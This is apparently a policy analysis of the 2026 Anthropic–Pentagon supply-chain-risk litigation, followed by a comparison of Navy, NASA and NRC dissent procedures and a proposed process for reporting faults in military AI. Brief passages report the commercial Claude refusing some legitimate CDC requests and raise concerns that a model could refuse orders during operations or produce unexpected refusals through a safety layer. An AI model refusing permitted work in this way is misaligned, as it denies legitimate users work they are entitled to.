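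The Pentagon also argued that a supplier with strong views about how customers should use its model might train those views into the next version. Government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to match its moral and policy judgments. Nobody can read a model's code to see what it will refuse, and a model that refused an order in the middle of an operation could get people killed.

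In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested that the company had meant any harm. Claude Gov has fewer restrictions than the version the CDC used, but the episode shows that a safeguard designed for the public can obstruct legitimate government work.

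The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, accepted much of this. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their opinion. They applied a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law's definition of that risk depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

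Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". It also accepted Hegseth's decision to exclude Claude entirely rather than examine every use of it by every prime contractor, which would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

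### The case for Anthropic

In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic acknowledged that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The company objected that Hegseth had skipped the ordinary ways of dropping a supplier and used a law meant for use against saboteurs.

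Lin agreed about the law before her, section 3252 of title 10, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert the system. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks through the global technology industry. Lin concluded that the law was aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its limits openly and asked the Pentagon to sign them.

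She also examined the technical claims. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo dated March 2, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic presented evidence that this is impossible, and the government did not rebut it. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. To change anything, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before the Pentagon approves it.

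The government's argument changed during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael said in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

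This concession weakens the Pentagon's case more than the kill-switch argument did. Every AI developer, including the companies that would replace Anthropic, shapes its next model through training. If this ability is the danger, the Pentagon would face it with any of them. Anthropic differed in its refusal to sign and in what officials inferred about its trustworthiness.

Signing the "all lawful uses" term would not have removed the danger either, because a company willing to retrain its model in secret could sign and do it anyway. Yet Hegseth was ready to drop the threat if Anthropic signed, and Michael was still seeking a deal the day after the designation. The Pentagon's best reply is that accepting the term shows a supplier is less likely to interfere. That is a reasonable argument for choosing a different supplier, but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security threat.

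Lin also found serious procedural faults. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but he discussed none in his letters.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, read the 2018 law similarly. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought it must also mean something deceptive and subversive. She therefore read the law as not covering a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting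 in court arguments* (2026).

At that hearing, Katsas and Rao seemed more worried about the technology itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas's concern that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao's description of it as "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

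### A refused term or a punished opinion

The two courts reached opposite results partly because they applied different laws. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252. But the courts also disagreed about the First Amendment, a question that does not depend on the wording of the two procurement laws.

To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Both courts found that Anthropic had shown the first two, but they disagreed on whether the speech caused the action.

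Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon made the designation only when Anthropic rejected a term the Pentagon considered essential. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports that in April all three judges, including Henderson, had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation.

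Lin interpreted the same months differently. Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years, but Pentagon officials did not raise the possibility that they were a security risk until after the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" when he announced the penalty.

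Amodei rejected the term and criticized the Pentagon in the same public statement on February 26, so the timing cannot settle the question. Michael's memo is better evidence because it lists both the contract terms and the public statements as reasons, which makes it hard to believe that speech played no part. It is much harder to know whether Hegseth would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. Lin thought the government had to prove that he would have, and that it had failed to. The D.C. Circuit majority saw no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, and thought rhetoric like Hegseth's was seldom a sound basis for judging the government's actions.

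### The question about the Maduro operation

Michael's memo gave as a further reason that, during active military operations, Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that its existing terms clearly permitted. He later said that an Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. In his view, the comment "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working".

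According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit's opinion describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January 3 operation, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic itself put those reports into the record, and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. In his February 26 statement, Amodei said the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations".

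These accounts are compatible if the executive asked a question and someone at Palantir or the Pentagon took it as an objection. But the public record does not contain the executive's words, and Lin noted that it does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality, Claude's ability to do the job or something else. Nobody has identified any step Anthropic took to stop that use of Claude, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to it.

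An official might reasonably have been alarmed that a company then negotiating for limits on military use had asked about a secret raid. If Anthropic had then pressed Palantir to withdraw Claude, the Pentagon would have had a serious problem.

But a supplier has good reasons to ask how customers are using its product, especially when it cannot see their prompts. An engineer who wants to know whether Claude made mistakes in an operation has to ask the contractor that ran it. Before the Dhahran strike, the Patriot program office had not asked its users how they were using the system. If the Pentagon treats such questions as evidence of disloyalty, a careful developer may decide not to ask them. Amodei's assurance should have resolved the matter, yet Michael still listed the episode as a risk in the March 2 memo.

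### The terms that rivals accepted

The January memo applied to every AI developer, so any new contract with Google, OpenAI or xAI should contain the "any lawful use" wording unless the Pentagon made an exception. xAI had accepted the wording by late February, although federal reviewers had concerns about Grok.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which would give OpenAI some influence through the system's design even where the contract allowed any lawful use. In a memo to Anthropic's staff, obtained by the news site The Information, Amodei called the layer "safety theater" and some of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about it "straight up lies". He was criticizing a competitor that had just taken his company's place, so his judgment needs independent support. A safety layer could help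 if it stopped a model from acting on a badly garbled order, but it could also produce the unexpected refusals that worried Katsas.

The government has since limited what any developer can do after delivery. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) describes a presidential memo from June that forbids suppliers to disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on without the government's prior approval. This is a sensible way to prevent the interference Michael feared, and it resembles how the Pentagon already handled new versions of Claude. But the rule also covers repairs. If OpenAI's engineers discovered a dangerous fault in a deployed model, they would need an official to take their report seriously and approve the fix before they could make it.

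| | Anthropic's terms before the dispute | The Pentagon's terms for AI suppliers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Most national security work, except lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Any lawful use |
| Who decides on a disputed use | The contract, with possible exceptions from Anthropic | The Pentagon, within the law |
| Developer's view of how the military uses the model | None directly | Not set by the "any lawful use" wording |
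| Changes to a deployed model | A new version, which the Pentagon tests and approves | No change without the government's prior approval |

Under the old terms, Anthropic's engineers had little more practical control than the new terms would give them. Apart from the two prohibited uses, the main difference was that Anthropic could cite a clause if it learned the Pentagon had violated it. Anthropic would have struggled to detect a violation because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The "any lawful use" terms settle who decides how the military uses Claude, but they do not specify how a developer's engineer should report a fault or who has to reply.

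### Where the case stood in December

Lin's August ruling removed the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but it did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. The government had already conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so Claude is still excluded from the Pentagon's systems. In its October petition, Anthropic argued that the D.C. Circuit had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also said he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The panel had called any such error harmless because Anthropic received the evidence on March 19 and responded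 without changing Hegseth's mind.

On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. No decision on the petition appears to be public as of early December.

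A victory might change little at the Pentagon. Its chief technology officer said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Other parts of the government remained interested in the company. In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. Lin thought this interest was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

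### Do suppliers now speak up less?

The best evidence so far is predictions. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies said that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology. Trade associations for government contractors wrote that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process". Henderson predicted that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

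Lin found that the government's actions would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and the government did not contest this. But this legal test concerns the expected effect of a penalty, and Lin did not count how many companies had kept quiet.

The evidence that businesses became wary of Anthropic is firmer. More than 100 corporate customers contacted the company about the orders, many of them afraid of being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Its rivals could see those figures too, and a board that had read them would be more reluctant to refuse one of the Pentagon's terms.

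Employees of OpenAI and Google, which both sell to the Pentagon, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, acting in a personal capacity. So did former service secretaries, retired senior officers and 149 former judges. By the time Anthropic filed its main brief in April, nobody outside the government had filed a brief in that court supporting the Pentagon. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reported that a technology trade group publicly expressed concern after the September ruling. But a trade group or an employee acting privately risks less than a company that objects in its own name.

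Testing whether suppliers have become less willing to report faults would require comparing how many faults AI developers reported to the Pentagon before and after February 2026, adjusted for the growing number of models in use. No such count appears to be public, and it would leave out faults that engineers chose not to write down.

The effect probably depends on what a supplier wants to say. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of a company that refused a contract term. Its reasoning about that refusal doesn't require the Pentagon to punish a developer that signs the term and then privately reports that its model misidentifies vehicles. Such a developer should be fairly safe and might gain trust by reporting the fault early. A developer that asks how its model performed in a particular raid has more reason to hesitate, because Michael counted a question like that against Anthropic.

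## Procedures that oblige someone to answer a warning

The Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms do not specify who must reply when an AI developer reports a fault. The US Navy, NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, have each assigned that duty in writing. Their procedures differ most in what must wait until the warning is answered.

| | Navy: SUBSAFE certification | NASA: formal dissent | NRC: differing professional opinion |
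|---|---|---|---|
| Who may object | The program manager, the technical authority and the safety office | Anyone, whatever their rank | Employees and contractors |
| Who must reply | The official who certifies the submarine | Successively higher managers, up to NASA's administrator | The head of the office or region responsible, or a deputy |
| By when | Before the submarine goes to sea | No fixed number of days | A target of 11 to 21 business days |
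| What waits meanwhile | The submarine | Nothing automatically | Nothing automatically |

### The Navy's SUBSAFE program

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), delivered to Congress, gives the Navy's explanation. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, inspectors checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the checks did not delay the vessel. About 14 percent were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 substandard joints. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room. Saltwater spray then shut down the reactor, and ice probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

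The inspectors had found a serious problem before the dive, but the schedule limited how far they could follow it up. The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months. The program covers only the parts that keep water out and bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Three separate offices at headquarters run it:

- The technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether to allow any exception.
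- The program manager looks after cost and schedule and must also meet those requirements.
- The safety and quality assurance office audits shipyards, contractors and the Navy's own organizations.

Before a new or overhauled submarine begins sea trials, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official, with the other two offices in the room. Any of the three offices can stop the process until someone resolves the issue. The official must discuss and resolve dissenting opinions before approving the submarine, and reviews it again after the trials. SUBSAFE has no deadline for answering an objection, but the program manager has a strong reason to get an answer because the submarine stays in port until then.

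SUBSAFE also requires a written record of each piece of work, such as a weld form or a pressure test result. The Navy will not certify a submarine without that record, however good the work was. Under such a rule, the RAF would have had to ground its Chinook Mk2 in 1993 because the engine software was unverified, unless a separate technical authority had agreed to an exception.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only the *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 and was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the program, said 61 years after the *Thresher* sank that no certified submarine had been lost at sea. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 over that time. SUBSAFE doesn't explain all of the difference, because submarines, training and navigation also changed a great deal,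 but this long record is better evidence than exists for any other dissent procedure.

SUBSAFE did weaken once. In the mid-1980s, Navy reviewers found complacency "fostered by past success" and people who treated standards as goals. The Navy set up the independent safety office only in 1985, to tighten compliance. The program also needs many skilled people. Sullivan said the Navy had hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998, for a net gain of 300, and that he still worried about having enough to oversee the work.

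An AI version of SUBSAFE would need equally clear requirements. Inspectors know what a sound pipe joint looks like, but the Pentagon has no comparable standard for how often a model may misidentify a vehicle.

### NASA's formal dissent

NASA began studying SUBSAFE in August 2002. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002), published that December, noted that the Navy had a separate organization check compliance independently of program managers. Six weeks later the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The accident board recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority to control technical requirements and all exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under the Pentagon's 2025 strategy, by contrast, program leaders supervise and rate their technical experts.

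NASA first planned to copy the Navy's system of formal warrants, then dropped the idea, according to Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Instead, it gave its engineers and its safety staff their own funding and reporting lines, separate from the project manager's. These lines also carry formal dissents:

1. Someone disagrees with a decision, believes it is against NASA's interests and tells a technical authority, often the project's lead systems engineer.
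2. Both sides agree on a written description of the disagreement.
3. Each side sets out the risks and effects of the decision as it sees them.
4. A manager decides.
5. If the dissenter is still not satisfied, the technical authority helps take the case to the next level, and if necessary to NASA's administrator.

The dissenter needs data and a clear argument. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, rules out objections such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it". This keeps minor disputes away from senior managers. The need for data would have made it hard for the Ajax trials commander, who had no measurements, to dissent this way.

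Hyde and colleagues also describe what NASA calls "churn". Sometimes a program puts off decisions because an engineer is threatening to dissent. More often, the program has accepted a risk, the engineers still disagree, and the argument drags on because nobody files a dissent that would settle it. A formal procedure can save time only if people use it.

There is little evidence of how often NASA's dissent procedure changes a decision. According to NASA's slides, dissents have led to beneficial changes in numerous cases. But *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review that compared several agencies, found that NASA measured the procedure's performance only through staff survey questions.

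### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

NRC staff can use "non-concurrence" to object to a draft document and a "differing professional opinion" to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. NRC (2023) sets out the second procedure in detail. The objector fills in a form explaining the disputed position, its importance for safety and the alternatives. A program manager screens the form, and a panel, normally of three experts, reviews it. One panelist is chosen from a list that the objector may supply, and nobody on the panel may have authority over the objector.

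The director must give the objector a written decision with reasons but does not have to follow the panel's report. Employees can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal. An engineer at an AI developer would be in much the same position as those contractors. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of federal agencies, found that some do not let contractors use their dissent channels at all.

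Objectors must carry out the decision even if they still disagree, and the disputed position normally stays in force during the review. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, gives an example from the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators had exploded during a test. The NRC let the owner run the reactor for up to 62 days without it, and staff then filed differing opinions. In 2023 the NRC's goal for answering such an opinion was 135 business days, or about six months. At that pace, the answer could easily have come after the 62 days had ended. Staff can file a non-concurrence earlier, while the document is still a draft, but Harrison notes that a manager could sign the draft before the review ended if there was a "compelling reason".

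In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling differing opinions to 11 to 21 business days, and for non-concurrences from 59 days to between 11 and 15. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff now rank each objection by its importance for safety, check whether the agency has already answered it, and work on nothing else until they finish. Two trial non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 days. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had called for faster answers and for ways to settle disputes without escalating them. The new schedule would have helped at Palo Verde, but two short trials are not enough evidence that a panel can settle a difficult engineering question in a month.

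Surveys suggest that many staff distrust the process. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum 2018) reports that 68 percent of employees said in 2015 that they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. Twenty percent had heard of someone who received a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* says that only 15 percent would be willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion. The Union, for which Lochbaum worked, campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, but the NRC's own Office of the Inspector General also found that employees worried about the consequences of using either procedure.

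Lochbaum's most alarming figure comes from a 2016 survey in which every respondent who had filed a differing opinion reported negative consequences, but he acknowledges that there may have been only one such respondent. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) is more reliable because 2,132 of 2,802 employees took part. Scores had fallen in every category since 2015, though those for the differing-views process had fallen less than most. Non-supervisory staff rated the process significantly lower than the workforce as a whole did.

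Harrison collected more than 400 complaints about the two procedures. Objectors mostly doubted that the procedures led to good decisions, while the managers who had to reply mostly complained about staff hours and delay. The 2026 reform addresses the managers' complaint more directly than the objectors'. Harrison's interviewees widely agreed that the NRC should keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff need a formal way to get an answer. That argument is reasonable for a regulator's employees but less convincing for a weapon, where the answer matters mainly because someone might change the weapon or stop using it.

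### What reaches the military from AI developers

People outside the Pentagon now have several ways to find faults in an AI model, but none of the public arrangements appears to require anyone to report those faults to the troops who use the model.

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Hegseth's January memo calls for military use of the same models within 30 days after release, so reviewers have at most about 60 days to find a fault and pass it on. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported, so outsiders cannot tell whether weapons program offices receive the findings. Even if they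 do, officials may go ahead with a model anyway, as they did with Grok after the National Security Agency's review.

Outside evaluators have gained unusual access to two AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A program office can read these reports, but a report on a general model may not show how a version adapted for a combat vehicle interprets thermal images. The Pentagon has also excluded Anthropic's models from its systems.

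AI incident reports mostly go to bodies outside defense acquisition. Under California's SB 53, large developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but an AI system misidentifying a vehicle would seldom qualify. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States did not sign it, and The Next Web reported that it sets no deadlines.

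A developer's engineer who works at a military site can warn users fastest, as a Raytheon employee did at the Patriot headquarters in Kuwait in 2003, and can see failures that the developer cannot see from its offices. But secrecy rules may prevent the engineer from describing those failures to the colleagues who could correct the model.

Inside the Pentagon, the program manager is responsible for watching for such faults. Courtney points out that the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI requires managers to have a way to "detect, track, and respond to deviations in performance" after fielding. He adds that the monthly reports Hegseth ordered focus more on new AI capabilities than on those already in the field. A developer can help a manager meet this duty, but only if it knows whom to write to.

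### A notice about a targeting aid

Suppose that a company supplies the model in a targeting aid for an Army combat vehicle. The aid labels what the vehicle's cameras see, and the crew decides whether to fire. Three months after delivery, one of the company's engineers finds that the aid confuses civilian fuel tankers with rocket launchers. All the details are invented. Unlike the Patriot message of February 1991, this notice gives a threshold and an action that crews can take at once:

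> Version 4.2 sometimes labels civilian fuel tankers as rocket launchers when the crew views them from the side with the thermal camera. Beyond 1,500 meters, the aid mislabeled 36 of 200 test images (18 percent), compared with 3 of 300 (1 percent) at shorter distances. As an interim action, we recommend turning off the "launcher" label for thermal images beyond 1,500 meters before the next mission. The aid will then show "unidentified vehicle" instead, even for real launchers, so crews will have to identify those by other means. We have not tested the aid in rain or dust. We ask that you confirm receipt within 24 hours and tell us within five working days whether you have adopted the interim action and, if not, why.

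Turning off the launcher label removes the false information, but crews will take longer to recognize a real launcher. The notice could instead have told crews to check every label twice, but automation bias would weaken that check, and MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures among the weakest remedies.

Someone must then sign for the remaining risk, and who signs depends on how large it is. For a rough estimate, suppose that each crew sees 50 tankers under these conditions over the life of its vehicle. With the label on, the aid would mislabel about nine of them (50 × 0.18). If crews fired on one in every 100 mislabeled tankers, we would expect 0.09 wrongful attacks per vehicle, or about nine in a fleet of 100.

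A wrongful attack would probably kill people, and this rate is far above the one in a million that would let a program manager accept the risk alone, so the risk is almost certainly high. To leave the label on, the program would need the users' formal agreement and a signature from the Army's top acquisition official or that official's superior. Removing the label should greatly reduce the risk, and a less senior official might then be able to accept it. The developer does not sign, because the government decides which risks its troops take.

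The notice then has to pass through a classified program:

1. The developer writes it from unclassified test images and sends it to the prime contractor and the program office at the same time, so that neither can hold it up. Courtney notes that the office in charge of a combat vehicle usually also manages its targeting aid. A developer that only licenses its model to the prime contractor may not know anyone in that office, so the license should name a contact.
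2. The program office enters the fault in its hazard tracking system. It may classify the notice once someone links the fault to a particular vehicle or unit. From then on, only people with clearances can discuss those details, so the developer needs at least one cleared engineer.
3. Government testers repeat the test with military images that the developer may never see.
4. The program office sends the interim action to every unit that has version 4.2 and keeps a list of those that have confirmed it. It does not wait for the testers, because the label takes a moment to turn off.
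5. The responsible official signs for the remaining risk or withdraws the aid.
6. The program office sends the developer an unclassified reply that says whether it has adopted the interim action and whether it wants a new model. The reply leaves out the units, places and numbers of vehicles.

If no one replies within five days, the notice should go automatically to the program manager's superior and the user representative. The escalation follows NASA's practice, and the written answer follows the NRC's. The power to stop comes from SUBSAFE, but here it applies to one label instead of the whole vehicle.

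A corrected model will take longer, and crews may have to work under the interim action for months. The government must approve any change to a model that troops depend on, and Courtney writes that Army software cleared for an office network needs a separate assessment before soldiers can use it in the field.

### The military's objections

An enemy could use a notice like this one to draw American fire onto civilians by parking fuel tankers where crews were likely to see them, so the Pentagon would have good reason to restrict who reads it. But the units that use the aid have to know about the fault, and a developer that gets no reply cannot tell whether the program office is quietly fixing it or has lost the message. A short unclassified answer reveals little, though even a request for more tests in snow might suggest where the Army expects to fight.

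Officials may also fear that suppliers will use notices as leverage. A company could exaggerate a fault to sell an upgrade, protect itself from blame or discourage a use it dislikes. After the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon is unlikely to accept a procedure that lets a supplier halt an operation. In the example, the developer has a right to an answer but cannot switch anything off. The Pentagon could also require the developer to hand over its test images, so that government testers could quickly expose an exaggerated claim.

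Overload is harder to solve. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and receives at most about ten formal objections, which suggests that a right to a written answer need not overwhelm an agency. But the number may be low partly because staff are afraid to file. An AI developer has no such fear if each notice protects it from blame, and its models make many small errors that change with every version. If the Pentagon adopts new models every 30 days, a program office could receive a new list of faults before it has dealt with the last one.

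The Pentagon could reserve formal notices for faults that might kill someone under conditions the developer can describe, and collect the rest in a regular report. Whoever sorts the faults could still mistake a serious one for a minor one, as Patriot's technicians did with the clock error. Anyone who classes a fault as minor should therefore have to sign the decision, give a reason and send both to the developer, who may have test results that prove the decision wrong.
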